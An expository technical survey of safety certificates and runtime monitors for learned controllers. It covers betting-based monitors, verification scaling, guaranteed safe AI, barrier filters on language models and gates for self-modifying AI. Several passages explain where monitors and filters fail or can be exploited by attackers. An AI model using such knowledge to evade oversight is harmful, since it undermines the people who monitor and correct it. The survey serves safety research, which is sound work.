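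Suppose that the real hill is steeper than the model, and that at its steepest point the probability of slipping is 0.75 instead of 0.25. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.75 × ln 1.375 + 0.25 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.205

per step. Reaching a wealth of 100 requires a total growth of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so a 1% monitor typically raises an alarm after about 22 steps.

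The experiments used gentler slopes, which are harder to detect. On the gentlest, the probability of slipping rises only to 0.3125. The table shows how many steps a 1% monitor typically needs if this probability stays constant.

| Probability of slipping | Stake 1/3 | Stake 1/2 | Stake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32 | 22 | 13 |
| 31.25% | 465 | 597 | wealth shrinks |

A stake of 1 is the best of the three against the large fault. Against the small fault, it loses money over time even though every bet has a positive expected gain, because the losses from forward steps outweigh the gains from slips once they compound.

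The value of b matters just as much. If the engineers know only that the distance cannot fall below zero, they must set b to the current distance, which is 5 at the steepest point. Even if they treat any average rise as the violation, the monitor then needs about 4,600 steps to detect the large fault. It can never detect the small fault, because the robot still approaches its target, but at three quarters of the required rate.

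### Learning where to bet

The size of a fault isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to set its stakes based on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues tested two rules for doing this. The first uses the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest on past scores. The second, which is quicker to compute, divides the sum of past scores by twice the sum of their squares and caps the stake at ½. Both rules set the stake to zero if past scores add up to zero or less. The monitor can weight all scores equally, or give more weight to recent ones or to those from nearby states.

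The walker with a floor at height 0 shows why it matters where a monitor bets. The walker's certificate, 1.5^(x−20), is valid everywhere except at the floor, where the walker spends a third of its time. If a monitor bets only there, and its wealth changes by the same factor as the certificate, its wealth grows by 50% each time the walker leaves the floor. It never shrinks, because the walker cannot move down from the floor. The wealth passes 100 after twelve such moves, which take about 90 steps, while the walker takes 49,800 steps on average to fail. In practice a monitor would need longer, because it would first have to learn to bet at the floor.

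A monitor can also lose its wealth before a fault begins. With a constant stake of 0.5, the hill robot's monitor typically has a billionth of its wealth left after 1,000 steps on a normal hill. It would then need about 122 steps instead of 22 to detect the large fault. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore keep part of the capital in reserve and open new accounts at regular intervals. In one version, the fifth account receives 2.4% of the capital, enough to reach the alarm threshold by itself in about 40 steps. The bound on false alarms still holds because the new accounts use only existing capital.

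Each monitor ran 50 times per setting with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The table gives the share of disturbed runs in which each monitor raised an alarm.

| Benchmarks | All scores count equally | More weight on recent scores | More weight on nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic systems, including the hill | 62.2% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Heating, water tanks and motion control | 29.7% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
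| Learned policies with neural certificates | 10.7% | 10.8% | 43.1% |

In one heating test, the system had lost 8% of its heating power. The condition failed at about a quarter of the observed states but held on average over the run. The monitors that did not account for location missed the fault in all 50 runs, while the one that gave more weight to nearby states detected it in every run, after a median of 3,043 observations. The neural certificates came from Badings and colleagues' work on logarithmic certificates. Runs without an alarm in that row are not necessarily misses, because a disturbance may not violate the condition in a particular run.

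Monitors can miss a small fault even when it persists. When a motion controller lost 5% of its feedback, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each monitor missed the failure in more than half of the runs, which lasted up to 32,768 observations. With a 20% loss, every monitor detected the failure in every run.

Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound that explains this pattern. If the expected score is at least m at every step, no score exceeds 1 and the stake is m/2, then a monitor with its full capital raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

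(8/m²) × ln(1/(δγ))

steps. For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, this is 244 steps for m = 0.5 and about 24,000 for m = 0.05. A fault one tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect.

### Monitoring a barrier over a finite run

Cao, Wu and colleagues developed a similar monitor for learned barrier certificates. The simplest version raises an alarm when B reaches 1/α times its starting value, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability. This is equivalent to betting the entire wealth at every step, with the score scaled by the current value of B. The alarm can be late. For the walker with a floor and α = 1%, it comes only when the walker first reaches height 12, which takes about 1,870 steps on average. If the starting value B(x₀) is α or more, the alarm cannot come before B reaches 1, which may be when the system fails.

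The adaptive version bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when B has been falling. It gradually gives less weight to older changes, because otherwise an early fall in B could hide a later rise.

When a run has a fixed length of K steps, the alarm threshold can also vary with time. At step t it is

a^(K−t)/α.

With a = 1, this is the constant threshold 1/α. With a above 1, it starts higher and falls to 1/α by the end, which avoids alarms caused by brief disturbances at the start. With a below 1, it starts lower, so alarms come sooner, but the bound on false alarms rises from α to α/a^(K−1). Cao, Wu and colleagues show that if a fixed schedule of thresholds drops below 1/α at any step, some valid process will exceed the permitted false-alarm rate.

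The simulations used 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with K = 400, α = 5% and a = 1. When the certificate was valid, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive monitor and 4.8% for the simple one. A disturbance from step 100 onwards then invalidated a system's certificate. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states with the adaptive monitor and 18% with the simple one. Raising the initial threshold 55-fold reduced the adaptive monitor's highest false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 0.1%, and reduced the share of starting states where its alarm rate exceeded 5% after the disturbance from 82% to 80%.

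An alarm can trigger a stop, and the recorded runs can be used for retraining. In another system, whose learned barrier was invalid from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, and retraining the policy and barrier on the recorded runs reduced it to 0.04%, with no alarms. An alarm means that the certificate can no longer be relied on, but not necessarily that a failure is near. In the disturbed system, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe, and retraining the barrier alone removed the alarms.

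### Stopping a robot arm

Cao, Wu and colleagues also monitored a *vision-language-action policy*, a neural network that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used the pre-trained policy π₀.₅ to control a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box-shaped region around the workspace.

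A separate barrier was trained for each task on 20 normal runs. Its input was 134 physical coordinates from the simulator, such as joint positions and object locations, so the monitor did not need access to the network's inner workings. Six faults were then introduced. Four rotated the policy's movement commands, and one of these also ignored small commands. The other two pushed the arm with a constant force. An alarm cut the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

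| Outcome of 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83 (46.11%) | 19 (10.56%) | 1 (0.56%) |
| Task completed | 12 (6.67%) | 10 (5.56%) | 101 (56.11%) |

Evaluating the barrier and updating the wealth took an average of 0.43 ms of each 50 ms control step. The researchers used three additional runs to estimate how commands translated into movement, then corrected later commands accordingly. They did this without retraining the network or being told which fault was present.

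The initial threshold was set low because missing an exit has serious consequences. With α = 10%, this raised the bound on the false-alarm rate to about 27%. There were no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. With the constant threshold, the stop would have left 22% of faulty runs unsafe instead of 11%. Most of the exits without an earlier alarm happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise one.

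### Repairing policies and certificates

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) studies repair for noise-free systems with unknown dynamics. Its monitor checks the barrier conditions at each observed state, estimating the barrier's rate of change from two successive observations. It adds every state that violates a condition to the training data, and the policy and barrier are then trained together on the new data. This can reveal problems before any collision, whereas a monitor that checks only for collisions collects data only after one occurs.

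In one test of the method, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Before repair, it spent 93.99% of the time in safe states. Retraining on states from actual collisions raised this to 96.61%. Retraining on states that violated either safety or a barrier condition raised it to 99.13%, with fewer new states (548 instead of 878). The share of time in which the barrier's rate-of-change condition held rose from 45% to 91%. In another test, on a ship whose policy was already almost always safe, repairing only the barrier greatly reduced violations of the barrier conditions.

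Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that a repaired policy is correct. It could even be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. The repaired drone was still in unsafe states almost 1% of the time. The new certificate would have to pass a formal check to regain a guarantee.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks states the system has not yet reached. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, and a verifier checks the barrier conditions there. In a simulated satellite docking task, a lookahead of up to 20 seconds took less than 16 ms per step on average. For one network that a standard verifier could neither verify nor refute in two hours, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and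 in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. The monitor gives a warning before the system enters an uncertified region, but it requires a model of the dynamics and so far works only for systems without noise.

### What a monitor can miss

Limiting a monitor's false-alarm rate does not limit how many failures it misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every failure. The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that the certificate holds in states the system has not visited.

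The errors a monitor can detect also depend on what it measures. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line, with a model that puts the probability that a move succeeds between 65% and 85%. Wind raises the actual probability to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, so a monitor that only counts successes finds nothing wrong, but one that also records direction can detect the error.

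Kurečka and colleagues test the whole model instead of one certificate. They prove that, for models that specify ranges of probabilities, as this one does, every monitor with a bounded false-alarm rate can be matched by a betting monitor that raises its alarm at least as early on every run. Using a betting monitor therefore need not delay the alarm, but choosing what to bet on is difficult. Testing the whole model can also raise alarms about errors that do not affect safety, whereas a certificate monitor responds only to errors that affect how the certificate's value changes.

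Some faults produce no observable signs before they cause a failure. Suppose a worn part gives a drone a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing at each step but does not otherwise affect its flight. This fault may badly violate the certificate's condition, yet every state before the crash looks normal, so the crash is the first evidence of a problem.

An early alarm helps only if the system still has a safe fallback. A robot arm can lock its joints, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The fallback needs its own certificate, and that certificate's value must be low at the state where the alarm occurs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu warn that even a correct warning may come too late if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region.

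### Changing the policy during a run

The false-alarm bound requires only that the expected score, given everything that has happened so far, is at most zero, so the policy can change during operation. If an agent changes its policy but keeps the certificate B, the monitor tests whether B satisfies its condition at each visited state under the policy then in use. This is the requirement for a common certificate, checked only along the path the system takes. An alarm is evidence that at least one of the policies has broken the condition, but the total wealth does not show which one.

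Cao, Wu and colleagues update the policy and barrier only between runs and reset the wealth to 1 each time. To keep the chance of any false alarm over all runs at 5%, they suggest dividing that 5% among the runs, for example by giving the first run 2.5% and each later run half the previous share. The alarm threshold in the tenth run is then 20,480 instead of 20. Carrying the wealth over avoids this increase, because the bets remain fair when the policy changes between runs.

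If the agent also replaces its certificate, the monitor can keep its current wealth as long as each score compares two values of the same certificate. The new certificate may be trained on all earlier observations, but only later steps count as evidence about it.

Such a monitor does not detect jumps from one certificate to the next. For example, if the agent alternates between the two policies that each bring (x, y) to zero but together make x grow without limit, each policy's certificate falls while that policy is in use, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The designer has to add up the jumps separately, which requires no statistical test because the agent can compute both certificates at its current state before it changes policy.

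## How large a system can be certified?

A monitor only has to compute the certificate at the states the system visits, while a proof has to cover every state the system could visit. The work of a proof grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis has 100 million points for four variables and 10^20 for ten. A computer that checks a billion points per second finishes the first grid in a tenth of a second and the second in about 3,200 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine 100 times as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time.

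### Five variables with noise

For systems with continuous noise, neural certificates with a complete proof currently reach about five variables. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) reached this size in *Training with Hard Constraints* by merging training and verification. Their program divides the state space into cells, computes an upper bound on how badly the certificate could violate its conditions in each cell, and trains the certificate to reduce the sum of these bounds. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid at every state, so no separate verifier is needed. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

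The test system was geometric Brownian motion, which has linear drift and noise whose strength depends on the state. It was chosen because variables can be added without changing its form. The table shows the computing resources needed to certify a 95% chance of reaching a target safely.

| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
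| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The earlier method of Neustroev and colleagues used 92,911 cells for two variables and ran out of memory at three. The newer method is a large improvement, but each added variable still multiplied its running time by about 20 on average. At that rate, ten variables would take about 12,000 years.

Training a policy together with the certificate takes longer. In the hardest such task, which had three variables, a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft had to move from near-hover to forward flight. The program took 23 hours and certified at least a 95% chance of success. Every simulated flight succeeded, so the true chance is probably higher.

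### Ten variables, with gaps

To reach ten variables, Kong and colleagues gave up checking every state. They train a certificate in the ordinary way and then freeze all of it except the last layer. The certificate's conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights that satisfy them at N randomly drawn states and give the best bound. If the layer has d adjustable parameters and

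N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

then with confidence 1 − δ, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set that a random draw hits with probability at most ε. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

With d = 44, a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is 0.013%, the figure Kong and colleagues report for ten variables. Their computation took 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 99.9994%, provided the conditions also hold on the remaining 0.013%.

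Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee nothing inside this gap, which can be wide in high dimensions even though its volume is small. If the states fill a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 0.013% of the volume has sides 41% as long. In two dimensions, the figure is only 1.1%. Ruling out a bad ten-dimensional cube with sides 1% as long would require an ε of 10^−20, which takes about 10^22 samples. The method therefore avoids exponential computation only by allowing the gap, since the number of samples needed to rule out a bad cube of a given width still grows exponentially with dimension.

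### Bound propagation

A proof that needs fewer cells takes less computation, so much of the progress has come from tighter bounds on each cell. Consider a system that multiplies its state x by 0.9 at every step, with V(x) = x, on the range from 1 to 2. Interval arithmetic puts V between 1 and 2 before the step and between 0.9 and 1.8 after it. These ranges overlap, so the check fails, even though V always falls. Splitting the range into seven cells fixes this, but in ten dimensions the same split along every axis would produce about 280 million cells.

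*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. In the example, it computes the drop as x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which is at least 0.1 on the whole range, so one cell is enough. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, applies this to neural networks. The verifier encloses every nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For example, when z is between −1 and 1, the activation function max(0, z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2, which is too high by up to 0.5. If z is between −0.1 and 0.1, the corresponding line is too high by at most 0.05, and if z cannot change sign, there is no error.

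When the bound for a cell is inconclusive, the verifier splits the cell and tries again, which is called *branch and bound*. It can split along the axis that affects the bound most, so variables with little influence may need no splitting. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of cells at once. Training can also use the bounds directly, as Kong and colleagues do. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, this made the result five times faster to verify than training on counterexamples. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to tighten the bounds further with higher derivatives, which takes slightly more computation per cell.

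None of this removes the exponential worst case. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, and verifiers for large networks usually can't prove every true property.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that show what these tools can attempt. One tests whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can change the label assigned by an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another checks whether safety certificates hold throughout the state space of nine control tasks without noise, each with two to six variables. The size of the network matters less than the size of the region the proof must cover, but small regions can be hard too. In preparatory runs for a third benchmark, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000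 checks around single images within 1,000 seconds each, although the classifiers had been trained to make verification easier.

*Reachability methods* compute a region that contains every possible next state, then the region after that, and so on, so they don't have to cover the whole state space. They suit short horizons because the error compounds. If each step makes the region 1% too wide, it is about 21,000 times too wide after 1,000 steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this error by preserving the relations between successive states. It still calls scalability the central obstacle and says that current solvers cannot handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

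The next table compares the system sizes reached so far. For the two benchmarks, it gives the sizes of the problems posed, and the tools may not have solved all of them.

| Evidence | Year | System | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof at every state, with noise | 2022 | Žikelić and colleagues' reach-avoid tasks | 2 variables |
| Proof at every state, with noise | 2026 | Kong and colleagues, policy and certificate trained together | 3 variables |
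| Proof at every state, with noise | 2026 | Kong and colleagues, certificate only | 5 variables |
| Proof at every state, without noise | 2026 | Control benchmark in Ladner and colleagues | 2 to 6 variables |
| Proof near one given input | 2026 | Image benchmark in Ladner and colleagues | 150,528 inputs |
| Guarantee with high confidence, except on a small set | 2026 | Kong and colleagues, sampled states | 10 variables |
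| Test runs only | 2026 | Cao, Wu and colleagues' barrier for a robot arm | 134 inputs |

Ten variables is a small number for a robot. Even a rigid drone has twelve, which describe its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing.

### Splitting a task into certified parts

A long task may be easier to certify in stages. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues tried this in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023). Their simulated agent had to cross a square building of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite corner without touching a wall, while noise disturbed every step. A single policy trained for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and their program could not certify it.

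The researchers then marked a small region at the centre of each room and treated each trip between regions as a separate reach-avoid task. The program certified nine of these trips. Three of them form a complete route, with success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Each certificate covers every state in its starting region, so the next policy can take over wherever the previous one arrives, and multiplying the three bounds gives a lower bound of about 33% for the whole route. The route that looked simplest to the researchers, through the bottom right room, failed verification, so letting the program search for a route was useful.

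A bound of 33% is better than no proof, but it shows how quickly guarantees weaken when parts are chained. A chain of 100 parts, each certified at 99%, has a guarantee of only 37%. To certify the chain at 99%, each part must be certified at about 99.99%.

For this reason Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound for each part. Suppose V starts at 1 or below, is at least λ on the unsafe set, and falls on average to at most γ times its value at each step. Then V(xₖ)/γᵏ does not rise on average. If the system needs at least N steps to reach the unsafe set, V(xₖ)/γᵏ is at least λ/γ^N when the system gets there, so by Ville's inequality the probability of failure is at most γ^N/λ instead of 1/λ. With γ = 0.99 and other values typical of the nine rooms, this raises a guarantee of 90% to about 92%, and one of 99% to about 99.9%.

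Splitting the route shortens each task, but every part still has the same state variables, two here. To reduce the number of variables, the designer has to split the system itself. If ten variables form two groups of five that do not affect each other, two grids of 10^10 points replace one of 10^20, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two groups' failure probabilities. If the groups interact, each group's certificate has to account for any behavior the other group might show, which usually weakens both certificates.

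### Certifying a model of the environment

Another way to save work is to leave the policy network unverified and use a safety filter to check its actions against a small model of the environment. The size of the network does not matter because the filter checks one proposed action at a time. The designer still has to prove in advance that a safe action is always available, and the work this takes depends on the size of the environment model.

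In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this approach for advanced AI under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the model. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses such models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA aimed for quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

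The programme has since changed course. One strand would have used frontier AI to help experts build the models and to train verifiable systems. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for this strand because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It put more effort into the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann, the current programme director, recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because program code and circuit designs are already formal descriptions, which a hospital lacks.

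Abate describes methods that replace a continuous system with a finite one and bound the difference between them, so that a model checker can analyse the finite system automatically. But the number of states tends to become very large, and Abate notes that current algorithms produce either small models slowly or large ones quickly.

The difference between the model and reality also accumulates over time. Suppose the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most δ. The true average of a barrier capped at 1 is then at most δ above the modelled average. The barrier is therefore a c-martingale with c = δ, and

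P(failure within N steps) ≤ B(x₀) + Nδ.

To keep the second term below 1% over a million steps, δ must be below one in a hundred million. Few models of real-world systems are that accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) proposes a research agenda for agents that learn models with measurable error and correct them during operation. The formula shows roughly how small that error would need to be.

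### What a certificate for a language-model agent would need

Certifying a language model agent that answers messages, runs programs and edits files would require the same ingredients as certifying a drone.

The state includes the model's weights if they can change, the text in its context, the files and accounts its tools can change, and everything in the outside world that affects what happens next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the context alone could be any of about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. Checking a property for all texts is feasible only if they have structure the verifier can use, for example if a small automaton can describe them.

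The verifier also cannot assume, as the grid methods do, that neighbouring points behave alike, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Forcing the network to have a small Lipschitz constant would not solve this, according to the same paper, because the bounds loosen with every layer and the constraint prevents the sharp shifts of attention that algorithmic tasks require.

A language model is easier to certify than a drone in that it computes the exact probability of each next token, so nobody has to estimate the dynamics of the text it writes. But no one knows the probabilities of what a web page will contain, what a program will return or how a user will reply.

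**Inputs chosen by people.** An expected-decrease condition averages over noise, and users are not noise. Suppose that one message in a billion makes the agent fail. If messages arrive at random, the risk per message is one in a billion. If an attacker knows the message, the risk is 100%. The condition at states where a user can write would therefore have to be

B(x) ≥ the largest value of E[B(next state) | x, u] over all messages u.

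This is the same condition as for a common certificate, with the user's choice of message replacing the learner's choice of policy. If a single permitted message makes failure certain, B must be at least 1 at every state where someone could send it, and the certificate is useless. The designer would have to restrict what people can send or what the agent can do in response.

A program can check whether an agent has deleted a protected file or made a payment without approval, so these failures can define an unsafe set. Whether a paragraph about chemistry will help a poisoner depends on who reads it, and the agent's state does not record that.

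Existing proofs about language models are far more limited than this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for inputs close to a few given ones. The language benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition uses small classifiers with 128 hidden units. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each rewording of a question into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier is right everywhere in a box containing these lists. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the chatbot's reply.

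### Barrier functions on text and hidden states

Some researchers have nevertheless applied barrier functions to language models. Miyaoka and Inoue proposed one of the first such methods in 2024, called CBF-LLM. It puts a safety filter between a language model and its output. A second network scores the text so far with a number h, which is positive for acceptable text. In the usual discrete form of the barrier condition, the filter permits a token only if

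h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − α) h(text so far),

where α is between 0 and 1. If h starts above zero and a permitted token always exists, h stays above zero however long the text becomes.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the idea to a language model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The paper trains classifiers on hidden states from examples labelled safe or unsafe and treats the boundary between the two classes as the edge of a safe region. A control barrier function then turns this boundary into a rule for adjusting the hidden states while the model writes. The paper calls each learned function a "classifier", "constraint" or "barrier function", depending on its role.

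In both methods, the barrier argument can show only that the learned score stays on the safe side, given its assumptions. The researchers can only measure on examples whether a good score means harmless text. Cao, Wu and colleagues did not have this problem with their robot arm, because it is easy to tell whether an arm has left a box.

Suppose a model would write 1,000 harmful answers without a filter, and the classifier misses 2% of them. The filter can keep h positive in every case and still let 20 harmful answers through. The real number may be higher, because when the filter blocks one continuation, the model picks another that the classifier scores as safe, which makes harmful answers the classifier misses more likely to be selected. Attackers will also look for those mistakes. These filters may well be useful as classifiers with a sensible rule for intervening, but not as certificates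 of safety.

### AI-written proofs

Checking cells one by one makes the computation grow exponentially with the number of variables, but a proof need not check them this way. For example, suppose a system rotates its state and shrinks it by 10% at each step, and V(x) is the squared length of x. Rotation doesn't change the length, so V falls to 0.81 times its value at each step, regardless of the number of variables.

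AI systems are now very good at finding proofs. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) notes that they have written Lean proofs for open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Certificates are simpler theorems, and Cao, Song and colleagues have already used a language model to write Lean proofs for barrier conditions that automatic solvers could not handle. The limit of five or six variables will probably rise quickly for systems with enough structure. Trained networks with millions of weights are less promising, because short proofs about them may not exist.

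Developers are also using AI to build the verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that they wrote it largely by instructing an AI. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it in the main track, compared with one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Such errors are a reason to require proofs that a separate program can check, which the organisers hope to do eventually.

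Someone still has to supply the model of the world, however good the prover is. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. Three of them, including a sound verifier, apply to any proof in mathematics. The fourth is that the model in the proof matches the system in use. A proof about a drone needs this condition because it is about someone's equations for the drone, whereas proofs of Erdős's problems are about the mathematical objects that Lean's definitions describe.

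*Algebraic World Model* describes an AI system that has to meet this condition by experiment. It learns the rules of a game by playing, uses Lean to check every deduction from those rules, and tests the rules themselves against the game. The paper cites an earlier learned model that predicted every sampled move correctly but still lost because it had missed a key rule.

The definition of harm has the same weakness. Suppose the designers specify that an agent must never delete a customer's records, and an AI proves in Lean that the agent never will. The proof remains correct even if the agent overwrites every record with zeros.

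## Could certificates govern an AI system that modifies itself?

A certificate for a self-modifying AI system has to cover versions of the system that do not exist yet. Researchers debated how to do this in 2013 on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A later call for researchers, *seeking collaborators*, says the tiling problem concerns when one agent will deliberately modify another, usually its own future self. A property "tiles" if agents that have it make only modifications that preserve it.

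One participant described the goal as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure at each one. Logical proof was the obvious starting point, because if every modification comes with a proof from the same axioms, and the axioms are sound, then all billion conclusions are true.

### The 2013 exchange

Jacob Steinhardt, who developed the c-martingale bounds with Tedrake, replied that supermartingales as well as logic could give guarantees over extremely long horizons, even with some randomness at every step.

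Benja Fallenstein worked out what this might mean. Let X be the share of the universe's resources that a civilisation controls, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a civilisation that falls to 0 stays there. If the civilisation's strategy never lowers the expected value of X, then the expected value at any later time is at least today's value of X. Because X is never above 1, its expected value is also at most the probability that X is above 0. A civilisation with 99% of the resources therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever losing everything. Here 1 − X is a stochastic barrier certificate, like those used for drones and walkers.

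The upper limit on X is essential. Suppose a gambler whose fortune has no upper limit bets all of it on every toss of a fair coin, either doubling it or losing it. The expected fortune never changes, but the gambler is certain to be ruined eventually, much as in the counterexample to Clark's theorem.

Fallenstein then objected that this mostly restates the problem. The designers want a positive probability of never failing, and the supermartingale condition gives them no method for achieving it. The objection is partly right, because a certificate for a 1% bound exists exactly when the bound is true. But the restated problem is about one step instead of a billion, which makes it possible to check. Since 2013, researchers have built programs that search for certificates and prove them correct, so far for noisy systems of up to about five variables.

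For an AI system, Fallenstein suggested replacing the share of resources with a measure of the system's quality that reaches zero exactly when a catastrophe happens. Nobody has defined such a measure, so these programs cannot be applied to an AI system.

Steinhardt's original claim also needs the condition that later self-modifications tend to become less dangerous. Without it, a billion self-modifications cannot be safe, because certificates cannot help against a fixed risk at every step.

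### Risk balanced by information

Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests an approach in which an AI system could take a risk only if it expected to gain information that would reduce later risks by at least as much. Its designers would define a potential function combining the risk to humanity with what the system knows about the world and about human wishes, and permit only actions that do not raise this function on average.

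The learning walker shows that such a function can work when both the danger and what the walker learns are simple numbers. Its certificate was 1.77 times higher before it learned the safer policy than afterwards, because it did not yet know that policy. No one has written a comparable function for human wishes, and the difficulty of defining harm in terms of a language-model agent's state applies here too.

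Steinhardt proposed taking the average under a subjective probability distribution that there is reason to think is well calibrated. The guarantee depends on this calibration. If an agent follows a fixed plan and updates its beliefs consistently, its own estimate of its chance of ever failing already satisfies the condition, because today's estimate equals the average of the estimates it expects it might hold tomorrow. An overconfident agent can therefore meet the condition and still fail.

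A partial remedy is to spread belief over many models of the world. Suppose the agent gives the correct model a weight of at least w. The agent's estimated failure probability is a weighted average over the models, so the true probability is at most the estimate divided by w. If w is 1% and the estimate is 0.01%, the true probability is at most 1%. If none of the models is correct, this argument gives no bound.

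### Where the first guarantee comes from

Another participant asked where the statistical guarantees behind the supermartingale would come from. They said testing could supply them only if the test cases and future cases were independent draws from the same distribution; otherwise, every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt pointed out that not all statistical tests need this assumption.

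The betting monitors of Giacobbe and colleagues do not need independent samples, but they evaluate only the steps the system has already taken, so they cannot show that a new version will be safe in a new setting.

Recent work on AI agents has the same limitation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) certifies the reliability of systems made of several AI components. Each certificate holds only for the tasks, model versions and arrangement of components under which the developers obtained it. A model upgrade invalidates the certificate, so a self-modifying system would lose its certificate with every modification. The paper doesn't estimate how fast a certificate loses its value as conditions drift.

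### Scrivens's two requirements

The designers therefore need a way to judge each new version before it runs. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that classifiers cannot do this indefinitely but proofs can.

In Scrivens's model, a *gate* accepts or rejects each modification that the system proposes. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe proposal with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability tₙ. There are two requirements:

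- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so that the total risk stays within a budget;
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

Suppose the gate is a classifier that judges each proposal by some measured features x. Let ℓ(x) be the number of times likelier these features are for a safe change than for an unsafe one. To find tₙ, we can average ℓ(x) over the unsafe changes, counting only those the gate accepts. If the gate accepts very few unsafe changes, this average must be small unless ℓ is enormous. *Hölder's inequality* makes this precise. For any α > 1,

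tₙ ≤ C δₙ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = (average of ℓ^α over unsafe changes)^(1/α).

For example, let x be a single score that follows one bell curve for safe changes and another of equal width for unsafe ones, with their centres one standard deviation apart. Taking α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. If the designers keep the total risk finite by setting δₙ = 1/n², then tₙ is at most 2.7/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10, so even if every proposal is safe, the gate accepts fewer than ten on average, however long the system runs.

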